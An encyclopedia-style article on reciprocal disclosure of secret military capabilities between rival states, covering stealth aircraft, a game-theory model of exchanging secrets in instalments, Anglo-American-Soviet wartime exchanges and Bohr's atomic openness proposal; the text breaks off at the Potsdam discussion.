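# Reciprocal disclosure of secret capabilities between rival states

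## What rival states can disclose, and why each hesitates

Rival states practise reciprocal disclosure of secret capabilities when they tell each other about weapons, or other means of power, that each would normally hide. Allies in the Second World War did it while already wary of one another. The United States and the Soviet Union did it with missiles, and Argentina and Brazil with their nuclear programmes. In 2026 the United States and China were preparing for talks on artificial intelligence that raise the question of whether to do the same. Governments have also rejected such offers, or accepted them and then withheld some information.

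Disclosure here means telling a rival something true about a capability that the rival could not otherwise be sure of. This excludes bluffs and announcements of what the rival already knows from its satellites. In a reciprocal exchange, each side discloses in return for disclosure by the other. A rival is any state that may later use what it learns against the state that told it. The two need not be hostile now, so a wartime ally is a rival if its partner expects to face it as an adversary after the war.

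### Existence, quantity, performance and know-how

A state can disclose that a capability exists, how much of it there is (quantity), how well it works (performance), or how to build or operate it (know-how), and each disclosure gives away something different. The F-117 Nighthawk, an American attack aircraft shaped to evade radar, shows what a state can lose at each level, although Moscow gave nothing in return for what Washington revealed about it. The aircraft's history here comes from *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020), a study of when a government should show a rival what it has.

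The United States disclosed its stealth aircraft in stages. On 22 August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the country was developing stealth technology, but he did not say that a combat aircraft was about two years from deployment. The Pentagon did not unveil that aircraft, the F-117, until 10 November 1988, five years after the Air Force had declared it operational. Domestic politics influenced both dates. Brown's announcement helped to deflect criticism over a cancelled bomber, and the next administration waited until after an election. The 1980 announcement probably did little harm, since the American press had reported the research as early as June 1975 and the Soviets had read the coverage.

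Soviet planners would have learned more from the number of F-117s. Lockheed delivered 59 of the aircraft between 1982 and 1990, and the Air Force stationed them at a single new base in Nevada. A planner who knew that number could have estimated how many targets the force could strike in a night. A state that breaks its count down by base also shows its rival which bases to bomb.

Disclosing how well a capability performs can help a rival counter it, even if the design stays secret. From April 1977 American crews flew stealth demonstrators against a range of radars, some of them real Soviet equipment, and the radars could barely find them. From exact results, by type of radar and angle of approach, Soviet engineers would have learned what they had to beat, though not how the Americans had done it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends disclosing what a weapon can do but not how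 it works. In his example, a navy with an anti-ship missile convinces a rival that it can hit ships at a given distance while keeping the technical data to itself.

A state risks the most by disclosing know-how, because a rival can use it both to copy a weapon and to defeat it, and can pass it on to others. In 1999 Serbian air defences shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft near Belgrade. The Serbs reportedly gave pieces of it to Russia, whose scientists are said to have used them to improve detection of stealth aircraft.

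The damage from disclosure doesn't always increase in this order. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point to capabilities that, unlike tanks or missiles, work only as long as the rival doesn't know about them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. When a spy ring told Moscow, the Soviets developed countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of what they had lost. The damage came from revealing that the capability existed at all.

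### What a state gains and what it loses

Deterrence is the most familiar reason to reveal a weapon, since a rival can't take into account a threat it doesn't know about. George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, said "There's no deterrence in a black program", meaning a program whose existence is secret. Mahnken gives the cautionary example of Perimetr, a system that the Soviet Union built to ensure retaliation after a nuclear attack but kept secret for some time. Secrecy can also make a rival overconfident and therefore more willing to use force. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen identifies three situations in which states are likely to reveal secrets: when doing so could replace military action in a crisis, lower the risk in a contest of brinkmanship, or make up for weakness on the battlefield.

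Disclosure can also reassure a rival that it has less to fear than it thought. A state that knows what its rival's forces are and what they are doing is less likely to mistake an exercise for the start of a war, as happened with the NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983. Each side also has a selfish reason to want the other's weapons safe, since a weapon that goes off by mistake can ruin both. It is uncertain how much these dangers concern governments. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that Able Archer and similar scares did much to make them more open to arms control.

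Disclosure can also stop an arms race driven by an overestimate. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet Air Force flew its few M-4 bombers in a way that made the fleet look much larger. An honest count would have spared the Americans from preparing for bombers that did not exist. The Soviets made a similar mistake when they developed the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile, both very expensive, to counter a generation of fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which never entered service.

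Whether Washington should have regretted that Soviet expense is disputed. Mahnken counts a rival's wasted money as a benefit, and suggests revealing obsolete or dead-end projects to provoke more waste. A government that thinks this way has no reason to correct a rival's overestimate. The truth can also alarm a rival. After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet military raised its air-defence budget by 8% a year. Disclosure slows an arms race only when the truth is less alarming than the rival's guess and the disclosing state would rather calm its rival than have it waste money.

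The last gain is the rival's own secret, given in return. This makes an exchange worth considering even for a state that would never reveal the same fact for nothing.

Disclosure also has disadvantages, including the countermeasures and targeting discussed above. Even if a state shares no know-how, a weapon's outward features can be enough to help a competitor imitate it. The American B-1 bomber, which was developed in the open, influenced the design of the Soviet Tu-160. Disclosure also weakens a state's bargaining position, because the state can no longer offer that secret in a later exchange.

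The balance of these considerations varies by capability. Green and Long conclude in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when the adversary might fail to counter it. Both conditions held in 1983, when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet voice traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul of its communications. In the same years, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States was developing a way to interfere with Soviet military command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses cheaply, and Washington kept this capability secret.

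### Who goes first

Even if a swap would leave both governments better off, one of them has to suggest it. Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that proposing a bargain seems to show how eager one is for it, which deters both sides from speaking. Weisiger sees the same worry in Washington, Beijing and Moscow today, where a government that looks too keen on arms control invites the others to ask for political concessions in return. A record of past bargains helps, in Schelling's view, because it gives each side visible grounds to expect the other to compromise. Pressure for talks from a third country or an international organisation can also help, because neither rival then has to take the lead.

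Then a state has to disclose something. Schelling points out that a company's "right" to be sued is valuable because it lets the company make promises that others will believe. Rival states trading secrets have no court that could make their promises believable.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each side gains 100 from learning the other's secret and loses 60 from revealing its own. A full swap gives each a net gain of 40, but a side that learns the other's secret without revealing its own gains the full 100.

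| Result for one side | The other discloses | The other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| It discloses | +40 | −60 |
| It withholds | +100 | 0 |

Each state does better by 60 if it withholds, whatever the other does. Both therefore withhold and gain nothing, although each would have gained 40 if both had disclosed. Exchanging at the same moment doesn't solve the problem, because either state can pretend to disclose and hand over nothing.

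Schelling's remedy is to divide the bargain into small parts. He imagines two parties who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other gives as well. Each is tempted to let the other pay first and then keep its own money. If they give in many small amounts, each can test the other's good faith by risking only a small sum, and stop the first time the other fails to pay.

If the two sides disclose their secrets in ten equal instalments, each gains 10 and loses 6 per round, for a net gain of 4. The side that goes first then risks 6 instead of 60, so who goes first matters much less. The natural side to start is probably the one that would lose least from its first disclosure, for example by revealing a fact the other already half knows.

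The instalments also give each side something to lose by cheating. Suppose that a side that cheats is cut off for good, and let δ (delta) be the chance, after any round, that another round will follow. A side that stays honest can expect

4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1−δ).

Suppose a side that cheats gains 10 once and nothing afterwards, while a side that stays honest gains 4 in each round. If δ is the probability of another round, honesty has an expected total value of 4/(1−δ), which is at least 10 when δ is 0.6 or higher. At δ = 0.5, honesty is worth only 8, so cheating is the better choice and the exchange breaks down. At δ = 0.9, honesty is worth 40.

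The threshold of 0.6 is the loss divided by the gain, 60 over 100. Thinner slices reduce what a side risks in any one round but don't change the threshold. If disclosing a secret hurts its owner by 20 and helps the rival by 100, the trade needs a δ of only 0.2. If the loss is 90 for the same gain, it needs 0.9. Rivals should therefore find it easiest to trade facts that help the receiver a lot and hurt the giver little, and safety information is an obvious candidate. Know-how about a weapon that both sides may use in a war should be among the hardest to trade.

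If both sides know that the tenth instalment is the last, neither has any future exchange to protect when it arrives, and each does better by withholding its part. Disclosure in the ninth round then earns no reward in the tenth, so each side withholds in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Taken strictly, this reasoning also rules out Schelling's Red Cross bargain. Real officials may not reason ten steps back, and the temptation at each step is small, so some exchange could survive in practice. Still, dividing a fixed stock of secrets into instalments is not enough by itself. The two sides also need to be unsure when the exchange will end, or to keep having something new to disclose.

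*Conversations among Competitors* (Stein 2008) presents an economic model in which two competitors exchange ideas honestly because each can produce its next idea only by building on the other's last one. A competitor that cheats cuts off its own supply of new ideas. Weapons probably don't work this way, since a design bureau can usually develop its next missile without the enemy's help. But data on weapon numbers and deployments go out of date, so a state that wants to know what its rival holds this year will want to know again next year. This gives both states a reason to keep exchanging data regularly. A less encouraging result of Stein's model is that the more valuable ideas tend to stay within small groups.

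The example also assumes that a secret can be divided into equally revealing parts. This can be nearly true of a count, because a state can list its bases one at a time. But a design may be useless to the receiver until the last part arrives, or the first part may reveal the principle.

### Paying for a secret before seeing it

In the cases so far, each side has known what it was getting. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why buyers of information usually lack this knowledge. A buyer can't tell what the information is worth until he has it, and then he has no need to pay. Ordinary goods can be inspected before payment, but a state that lets a rival inspect a secret has already given it away. Legal protection such as a patent eases the difficulty between firms, but it won't stop an enemy air force from using what it has read.

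Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, replies that a buyer can often know beforehand whether a piece of information is relevant to him, but can't know whether the seller really has it and will report it truthfully. For states, this seems right about whether a capability exists and in what quantity. A general staff knows what it would do with a true count of the enemy's warheads, but can't be sure that the count the enemy gives is true. Arrow's problem remains in full for know-how, whose worth depends on the content itself.

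An honest state has an advantage because, as Schelling remarks, a true claim is easier to prove than a false one. The person making it can call in a doctor or open audited books. But rivals seldom have an auditor they both trust with military secrets, and the proof may be what they want to hide. Green and Long describe the choice facing a state with a secret capability. If it merely claims it can find the other side's submarines, it will probably not be believed, but if it demonstrates the ability, the other side can start work on a countermeasure. Firms have a similar problem. Anton and Yao, in *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information*, study innovators who signal how capable they are by disclosing useful knowledge, which also helps the competitors who receive it. Cryptographers have since found ways to prove some claims without revealing anything else.

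A disclosed secret can be false and still convincing. In 1983 and 1984 American engineers tried four times to hit a target missile with an interceptor. To deceive Moscow about the progress of missile defence, they had planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, but the first three attempts missed by too much for this to work. For the fourth, they removed the explosive and illuminated the target so that the interceptor's sensors would find it more easily, and officials then announced a success.

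Fakes of this quality weaken the instalment scheme, because a side can't cut off a cheat it hasn't noticed. If a false instalment goes undetected for one extra round, the cheat collects 10 twice, and the minimum δ needed to keep both sides honest rises from 0.6 to about 0.77. If the deception lasts five rounds in all, the minimum rises to about 0.9.

Partial truths are even harder to catch. Green and Long describe how the United States, in the 1980s, apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while feeding them misleading details about how it worked. Brown's 1980 announcement could have misled the Soviets even if everything in it was true, because an official who took it for the whole story would not have known that the aircraft was two years away.

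## Secrets exchanged among wartime allies, 1940–1945

Britain was the first to share its secrets, sending a small mission to the United States, then still neutral, in September 1940. Henry Tizard, the scientist who chaired Britain's Aeronautical Research Committee, led it. The mission shared some of Britain's best military technology, including the cavity magnetron, which made powerful radar small enough to fit in an aircraft, and details of the Merlin aircraft engine and the proximity fuse, which detonates a shell when it comes near its target. It also described British research on atomic energy. Churchill had told Tizard to offer the information without asking for similar disclosures in return, as Turchetti (2020) recounts in *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*.

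The British government did hope for something in return. *World War II British scientific establishment* quotes a July letter in which the British ambassador, Lord Lothian, told Roosevelt that his government "would greatly appreciate it" if the Americans reciprocated once they had full details of British devices. But Lothian was asking a favour, and Tizard handed over the secrets before the Americans had granted it.

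Sharing its secrets made sense for Britain because it could not fully exploit them alone. Its factories had other urgent war work, while American industry had spare capacity. Britain wanted the Americans to use what it gave them, and it would benefit from their radar production even if they disclosed nothing in return. Waiting was also dangerous, since a successful German invasion would have left Britain unable to use its secrets. The main risk of sharing them was a leak to Germany, so Lothian proposed a small, secret delegation. Some Americans also feared that their own secrets would reach Germany, because after the fall of France they thought Britain might soon be defeated too.

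Britain seems to have had good reason to be satisfied. An office at its Washington embassy began to manage further exchanges, and scientists travelled in both directions. In March 1941 Roosevelt signed the Lend-Lease Act, under which Britain received American military supplies, but the Act had enough other causes that it would be a stretch to credit the mission with it. Giving away its secrets also did not entitle Britain to American ones later, as it discovered when the Americans overtook it in atomic research.

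### The British–Soviet agreement of 1942

In Moscow in August 1942, Churchill had to tell Stalin that the Western Allies would not soon open a second front in Europe, and he offered an exchange of technical information to soften the news. The British and Soviet governments concluded the agreement in September as an exchange of notes, a treaty in the form of letters. Stalin's deputy, Vyacheslav Molotov, signed for Moscow. The British never published the text, and the UK Parliament's record of the *Exchange of Notes* still lists it as unpublished.

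Under the terms Turchetti gives from Foreign Office files, each side would supply "on request" all information about weapons, devices or processes that it was using against the common enemy or might use in future. If Britain refused a Soviet request, it had to offer a reasonable justification.

A state can ask only for what it suspects, so the words "on request" protected any secret whose existence the other side had not guessed. The duty to justify a refusal was more dangerous, because an honest reason could reveal that a secret existed. British officials saw the problem within weeks. Wilfrid Mann, a physicist negotiating about atomic energy in Washington, asked whether the agreement covered weapons that did not exist yet. The Allied Supplies Executive, the British committee in charge of such exchanges, replied at the end of October that officials should volunteer nothing but could supply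 what the Soviets requested.

Most of the exchange concerned radar, and in the first half of 1943 it went well enough for the committee to prepare a second Tizard mission, this time to Moscow. Tizard hoped that Churchill would give him the same instructions as in 1940, but Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, wanted to limit him to a short list of items. In June Molotov reported difficulties in assembling Soviet experts to meet the mission. By the Foreign Office's count of requests and disclosures since the agreement began, the Soviets also appeared to be learning about British equipment while refusing far too many British requests. They would not, for example, give details of their artillery or of the air expansion turbines designed by the physicist Pyotr Kapitza. On 23 August 1943 Oliver Lyttelton, the minister of production, shelved the mission.

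The British tally is weak evidence of who gained more, since it counts trivial and important items equally and comes from the side that felt cheated. The Americans had a similar grievance about synthetic rubber, although they were the first to refuse an exchange. In February 1942, with natural rubber scarce, Soviet officials offered to trade information on how to make Buna-S, a synthetic rubber suited to military tyres, and the Americans declined. In September a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch criticised that decision and thought that, with the Soviet process, new plants might already have been well under way. An American mission went to Moscow in December but failed to get an agreement, possibly because its leader, the president of a chemical company, had a private interest in the outcome.

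By the time talks reopened in July 1943, American scientists had found another process and no longer needed the Soviet one. Carroll Wilson, an adviser to the American science administrator Vannevar Bush, had complained that spring that the Soviets had "disclosed practically nothing" and received more than they gave. The head of the American military mission in Moscow agreed. Neither man took account of the offer of February 1942, made when the information would have been most useful to the Americans.

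### Trading intelligence with Moscow

The exchange of intelligence with Moscow went better. In *Sharing Secrets with Stalin* (1996), a history based on declassified British and American files, Bradley Smith disputes the previously usual view that intelligence flowed only to Moscow or was hardly shared at all.

According to a review of *Sharing Secrets with Stalin* (1996), the British began giving Moscow information from Ultra, their programme for breaking German ciphers, shortly before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. They passed on the content of the signals but tried to hide the source, since a leak in Moscow could have led the Germans to change their ciphers. The concealment was probably less complete than London claimed. Publishers Weekly's review of the book reports that the Western Allies shared information on Ultra and on Magic, the American programme against Japanese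 ciphers, despite official denials.

Protecting an intelligence source could mean withholding help that an ally badly needed. The online archive History Commons describes a British file in which officials debated whether to tell the Soviets that the Germans had broken Soviet codes. A warning would have saved Soviet lives and protected any secrets Britain sent to Moscow, but it would also have made the Soviets wonder how the British knew.

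The Soviets shared information about new German weapons, including a 150 mm cannon, the Tiger II tank and naval mines. They also reported the organisation and positions of Japanese forces, even though the Soviet Union and Japan were officially at peace. According to Publishers Weekly, weather reports from Siberian stations may have been the most valuable contribution. The Soviets lost almost nothing by sharing these reports, which were very useful to forces fighting in the Pacific.

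British representatives were often reluctant to share secrets without getting something in return, and some of the bargaining involved more than trading secrets. The Soviets asked Britain for weather intelligence and the call signs of German air force units. The Soviet security service, the NKVD, also offered information to Britain's Secret Intelligence Service if the British would release members of the Indian independence movement held in India, whom it wanted to use as agents against the German intelligence network in Kabul.

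Smith's evidence is compatible with the complaints about rubber and turbines, because the Soviets reportedly shared information about German weapons, Japanese forces and the weather, while the refusals concerned Soviet technology. A state that describes its enemy's tank to an ally reveals little about its own strength, apart from how good its spies are. Smith couldn't examine Soviet files, so he relied on British and American records. This is less of a problem for his claim that the British and Americans received useful material, since officers who complained about Soviet secrecy had little reason to invent Soviet generosity. Moscow's reasons for sharing or refusing, however, remain largely guesswork.

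Both Western allies had military missions in Moscow, but the Soviets restricted what foreign officers could see. In January 1943 Stalin told Roosevelt he was "rather surprised" by a proposal that an American general should inspect Soviet military sites. That spring some American officers wanted to make Lend-Lease conditional on giving American attachés and observers in the Soviet Union the same rights to visit sites and receive information as their Soviet counterparts had in the United States. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, advised against it in May because the main aim was still to help the Soviet Union as much as possible. The United States chose not to use its strong bargaining position, presumably because it needed the Soviet army to keep fighting. A conference record published by the State Department's Office of the Historian (1943) shows that Molotov accepted American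 proposals for closer cooperation "in principle" that November and left the practical measures to later talks with American generals.

Soviet spies took much of what the allies withheld. The Cambridge Five, a group of Soviet agents in Britain, passed on a great deal of secret material. Moscow had been receiving information about the American atomic project from the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others since the summer of 1942, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Moscow therefore had less need to trade its own secrets for this kind of information. Soviet leaders could also compare their allies' disclosures with their spies' reports and see some of what the allies had left out. Turchetti suggests that Soviet resentment at being left out may explain why the spying increased. That resentment can't explain why the atomic spying began, because the spying started before the British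 and Soviets had concluded their agreement on weapons.

### Britain loses its lead in atomic research

Britain had been less willing to share its work on the atomic bomb than its work on radar. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily, rather than the tons scientists had assumed. *Crucial?*, a study of the British contribution to the bomb, points out that this result strengthened Britain's position in later talks with the Americans. By the summer of 1941 a British committee had set out the steps needed to build a bomb. Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that when Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, the British were unenthusiastic because they thought they were ahead. Cherwell had warned Churchill that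 whoever owned a plant for enriching uranium could "dictate terms to the rest of the world", and did not want to depend even on a trusted neighbour.

A year later Britain had neither the steel nor the skilled workers to build even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, now worried that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed in June 1942 to share atomic information without restriction, but didn't put this in writing. The International Churchill Society (2013) notes that the Americans running the project could therefore be ignorant of the policy, or pretend to be.

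In December 1942 the Military Policy Committee, which ran the American bomb project under Bush's chairmanship, considered three policies on exchange with Britain in its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). The United States could stop all exchange, share everything, or share information "only to the extent that it can be used now by the recipient". The committee recommended the third policy and explained how it would apply.

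| Field | What the British could receive |
|---|---|
| Separating uranium by electromagnets | Nothing, because Britain was not working on it |
| Separating uranium by diffusion | Unrestricted exchange between the American firms building the plant and the British working on the same method |
| Making plutonium and heavy water | Results of scientific research, but no plant designs |
| Designing the bomb | Nothing |

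The committee believed that the only reason for allies to exchange military secrets was to help win the war. Britain had said it would not manufacture bomb material during the war, so the committee reasoned that knowing how to make it would not help the British defeat Germany, and that restricting this knowledge would make secrecy easier. Much of the argument came from a letter that James Conant, Bush's deputy on the committee, had written the day before. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* that Conant and Bush also suspected Britain of wanting the information for scientific and commercial advantage after the war.

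The rule took no account of what Britain had already shared. It also made Britain's shortage of factories a reason for the Americans to withhold secrets in 1942, though the same shortage had been a reason for Britain to share its own in 1940.

The committee then considered how much a break with Britain would harm the American programme. British work on diffusion and heavy water was useful but not essential. Canada might retaliate by withholding uranium ore, or heavy water from a plant that the Americans were paying for in British Columbia. The committee expected the loss of the heavy water to slow the programme without crippling it, but was less sure about the effect of losing the ore. Villa, in *Alliance Politics and Atomic Collaboration, 1941-1943*, shows that Canada's position was weaker than historians had supposed. By December 1943 the Belgian Congo had supplied 6,500 tons of high-grade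 ore, Colorado 2,000 tons of lower grades, and Canada 690 tons. A complete Canadian embargo would have cut American supplies by at most 10–15%. A British representative urged Canada to seize the heavy-water plant, but the minister responsible, C. D. Howe, apparently only explored the idea.

From December 1942 to August 1943 the Americans almost entirely excluded British and Canadian scientists from their atomic work, which infuriated the British. In February Churchill complained to Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins, who replied that the United States had broken no agreement. Bush went further and blamed the breakdown on a British "refusal to collaborate". He resented Britain's separate arrangements with Canada and with French scientists in exile. The Americans also distrusted Wallace Akers, a leading figure in the British project who came from the chemical company ICI, and they welcomed his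 replacement. In July Bush and the war secretary, Henry Stimson, met Anderson and Cherwell in London to draft new terms.

### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. They promised that their countries would never use the atomic bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. Neither would give third parties any information about the project "except by mutual consent". Britain also gave up any claim to postwar industrial and commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. This partly allayed the suspicion that Britain wanted the secrets for profit.

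Under the agreement, a joint committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would share all information among its members and their closest technical advisers. Scientists working on the same part of the research would also exchange information fully. Exchange about the design, construction and operation of large plants was left to "ad hoc arrangements" that the committee had to approve. This wording let General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the American project, withhold plant know-how, as his biographer Robert Norris points out in a comment on Wellerstein's article. British scientists worked at the bomb laboratory in Los Alamos from 1944, but the Americans kept them almost completely out of the plutonium plant at Hanford.

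Britain thus rejoined the project on unequal terms. The Americans also gained from their disclosures, because the British team made major contributions at Los Alamos. But that team included Fuchs, which bears out Conant's fear about secrecy. The clause on using the bomb held, and *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) points out that Britain formally consented to the attacks on Japan in 1945. The clause on third parties gave each government a veto over what the other could tell Moscow. It mattered a good deal in 1944, when Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the physicist Niels Bohr's proposal for openness about the bomb.

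The same clause conflicted with Britain's agreement with the Soviet Union. If Moscow asked about atomic energy, London would have to refuse and, in explaining why, reveal that it had agreed with the Americans to keep the Soviets out. Lyttelton described this difficulty in a memorandum four days after Quebec, on the day he shelved Tizard's mission.

His solution was a new agreement among all three allies. The physicist Patrick Blackett drafted one that allowed each party to refuse information without giving a reason. The State Department was sympathetic at first, partly because pooled knowledge might help against Japan. In December 1943 one of its officials, Elbridge Durbrow, realised that Britain might mainly want to avoid having to explain its refusals. American military leaders said in early 1944 that they saw no need for such a treaty, and by March British officials considered it dead.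 Lyttelton then let the British–Soviet agreement fall into disuse to avoid endangering the one with Washington.

### Did the Soviet agreement cause the American restriction?

The Quebec Agreement clearly damaged the exchange with Moscow. It is harder to establish whether Britain's earlier agreement with Moscow led the Americans to restrict atomic exchange with Britain. The timing makes it possible, since the British–Soviet notes came about three months before the American report. An ally that had promised Moscow information about future weapons would have been an obvious security risk.

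The *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* never mentions the notes. It discusses the restriction at length, and Britain's promise to Moscow would have strengthened its case for secrecy. The most likely explanation is that the committee didn't know about the promise. Turchetti reports that American officials objected when they learned of the notes and said nobody had told them. The British answered that the diplomat Averell Harriman had been present when Churchill proposed the agreement. The Foreign Office letter giving this answer dates from February 1943, two months after the report.

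The committee therefore seems to have reached its recommendation for other reasons. The notes could still have influenced Roosevelt, who had to approve the policy afterwards and could have heard about them by then. Showing that they did would require a record of what his advisers told him in the second half of December.

### As victory approached

A common enemy made these exchanges possible because an ally could use a shared secret against Germany. Both sides could also decide what to share by how soon it would help in the war. A radar set or a weather report could be useful within weeks, but the committee did not expect production of the bomb before the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945. Everyone involved could also see how valuable atomic knowledge would be in peacetime. The allies seem to have stopped sharing first the secrets that would keep their value longest after the war.

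Britain and the Soviet Union later exchanged less information about ordinary weapons. In May 1944 Cherwell argued that the Soviets should receive little high-grade information before the war with Germany ended, especially as they might not join the war against Japan. In June, after the Allies had landed in Normandy, the British government told Blackett to share as little as possible. British officials kept sending small amounts of low-grade material but asked for nothing in return, because bargaining might have led to more Soviet requests. In July the chiefs of staff told their mission in Moscow not to mention the 1942 agreement.

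According to a British count from the end of 1944, the United States had released technical details of 246 items to the Soviets, while Britain had released 11. The two countries may have counted differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. The United States still wanted Soviet help against Japan, which may be why it continued the exchange after Britain had largely stopped. In 1945 the British government would not even let its leading scientists attend the 220th anniversary of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow.

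## The atomic bomb and Open Skies as refused offers, 1944–1955

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England that the Americans and British were building an atomic bomb. He joined the British team, but his main aim was to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it. They refused. Over the next eleven years Washington and Moscow considered several larger exchanges of secrets but carried out none.

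### Bohr's case for telling Stalin early

Bohr set out his case in memoranda of July 1944 and March 1945, and later published long passages from them in an open letter to the United Nations, *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950). He argued that the secret would not last, because scientists would soon find simpler ways to produce the explosive material, and then any large industrial nation could make bombs. The American and British lead would end, leaving a permanent danger from an uncontrolled weapon. In his view, countries would need full access to each other's scientific discoveries and international control over every major technical enterprise, including military ones, to be safe from secret preparations.

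Bohr knew that the Soviet government would find this openness hard to accept, so he cared a great deal about timing. *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Meade, 2023) reprints a 1964 talk in which Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, explained Bohr's reasoning. Bohr did not expect the alliance to survive the peace as things stood. He hoped that Stalin would respond well if Western leaders consulted him while he was still an ally and offered him a share of the scientific and industrial benefits. In the March memorandum, Bohr warned that the same proposal could look like coercion if Western leaders waited until preparations for an arms race were well advanced.

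As a first step, Bohr suggested that the governments ask one another what each would do if atomic physics, whose outlines were common knowledge, led to something that required exceptional measures. The question would have hinted at a project without revealing any know-how. Bohr also thought that governments could judge each other's sincerity only by discussing what concessions each would make. This is close to Schelling's advice to start with a small instalment. But Stalin could have promised concessions without giving anything up, so he could have welcomed the talks and gone on building a bomb in secret. Only the inspections, which would have come much later, would have exposed him.

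### Churchill and Roosevelt refuse

Early in 1944 Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, described Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt, who seemed interested, but Churchill was not. Oppenheimer blamed Cherwell for failing to prepare Churchill for his meeting with Bohr that year, at which Bohr could hardly speak. Kimball (2022), in *The Atomic Bomb and the Special Relationship*, reports that Churchill allegedly told Bohr the new weapon was "just going to be bigger than our present bombs". Anyone who believed this had no reason to accept Bohr's argument, which depended on the bomb changing war altogether.

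Bohr's contacts also made him look like a security risk. In April 1944 he had received a letter from the Soviet physicist Kapitza inviting him to Russia. Bohr concluded that the Soviets were interested in atomic research, and sent a friendly but cautious reply.

A long talk with Roosevelt in August greatly encouraged Bohr. In September, however, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State, and initialled an aide-mémoire recording what they had agreed. The text in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* begins by rejecting the suggestion that the world should learn of the project as a step towards international control. The two leaders would keep the project in "the utmost secrecy" and continue to develop atomic energy together after Japan's defeat. The official American edition omits a third paragraph, which appears in *The Roosevelt-Churchill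 "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). In it, the leaders ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities, out of concern that he might leak information to the Russians.

Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood the proposal. Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk privately to Stalin, not to inform the world. The public would hear about the bomb only after the governments had agreed what to do about it.

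In his memoirs, Churchill gave a better objection to telling Stalin about the bomb. Stalin could have thanked his allies and asked to send an expert to see it the next morning. Kimball thinks Roosevelt reasoned in much the same way. Informing the Soviets and then refusing to share would make Stalin suspicious and might start a quarrel, so Roosevelt put off the decision. On this view, a state can't safely disclose that a weapon exists unless it has already decided what to say when its rival asks how the weapon works.

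Keeping the atomic bomb project secret could also make Stalin suspicious. The Soviets had learned of the project through espionage, so Stalin knew that his allies were hiding it from him. Roosevelt had known since at least September 1943 that they knew of it, and he had reason to suspect that Stalin was aware of the concealment.

### Bush and Conant change their minds about secrecy

Roosevelt did not show the aide-mémoire to his advisers. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, written on 25 September 1944, Bush complained that the president appeared to have settled postwar atomic policy with Churchill without consulting the Americans who had studied it. He suspected that Roosevelt wanted to keep the peace through an Anglo-American monopoly. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control*, Bush told Stimson that this might drive the Soviets to extraordinary efforts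 to build their own bomb.

On 30 September Bush and Conant sent Stimson a memorandum proposing a different policy. They estimated that the Soviets could have a bomb in three or four years. To prevent an arms race, they called for a free exchange of all scientific information under an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, industrial plant or military facility in the world. Turchetti quotes their view that the exchange would be "a great step forward in removing some of the dangers to civilization".

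Less than two years earlier, the same men had wanted to limit Britain to information it could use during the war. They changed their position because they were now asking how long anyone could keep the secret, not because they had become more trusting. If it would last only four years, the United States would be giving away an advantage it would soon lose anyway, and could get inspections in return.

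Bush also looked for a safer way to test the idea. *Biological Warfare: Vannevar Bush's "Entering Wedge"* (2012) describes his 24 October letter to Conant on the long-term control of biological weapons. He and Conant worked openly on that subject while secretly treating it as a trial for the rules they would recommend for the bomb.

Neither Stimson nor Bush forwarded the September memorandum to Roosevelt, who died in April 1945. The new president, Harry Truman, had known nothing about the bomb project or the Hyde Park agreement. Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy of the agreement.

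### What Truman told Stalin at Potsdam

In May 1945 Stimson formed the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials, to recommend how to use the bomb and what to do about it after the war. Bush and Conant argued for free exchange under international control. Groves thought the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, giving the United States a long advantage. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to press ahead with production and use the monopoly to make Moscow easier to deal with. On 6 June Stimson assured Truman that the United States would disclose no secrets until international control was in place.

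Two weeks later, Oppenheimer and other scientists persuaded the committee to support a much smaller disclosure, in which Truman would tell the Soviets that the United States was working on the bomb and expected to use it against Japan. He might also suggest talks about the bomb's future. This was still close to what Bohr wanted, though it came very late.

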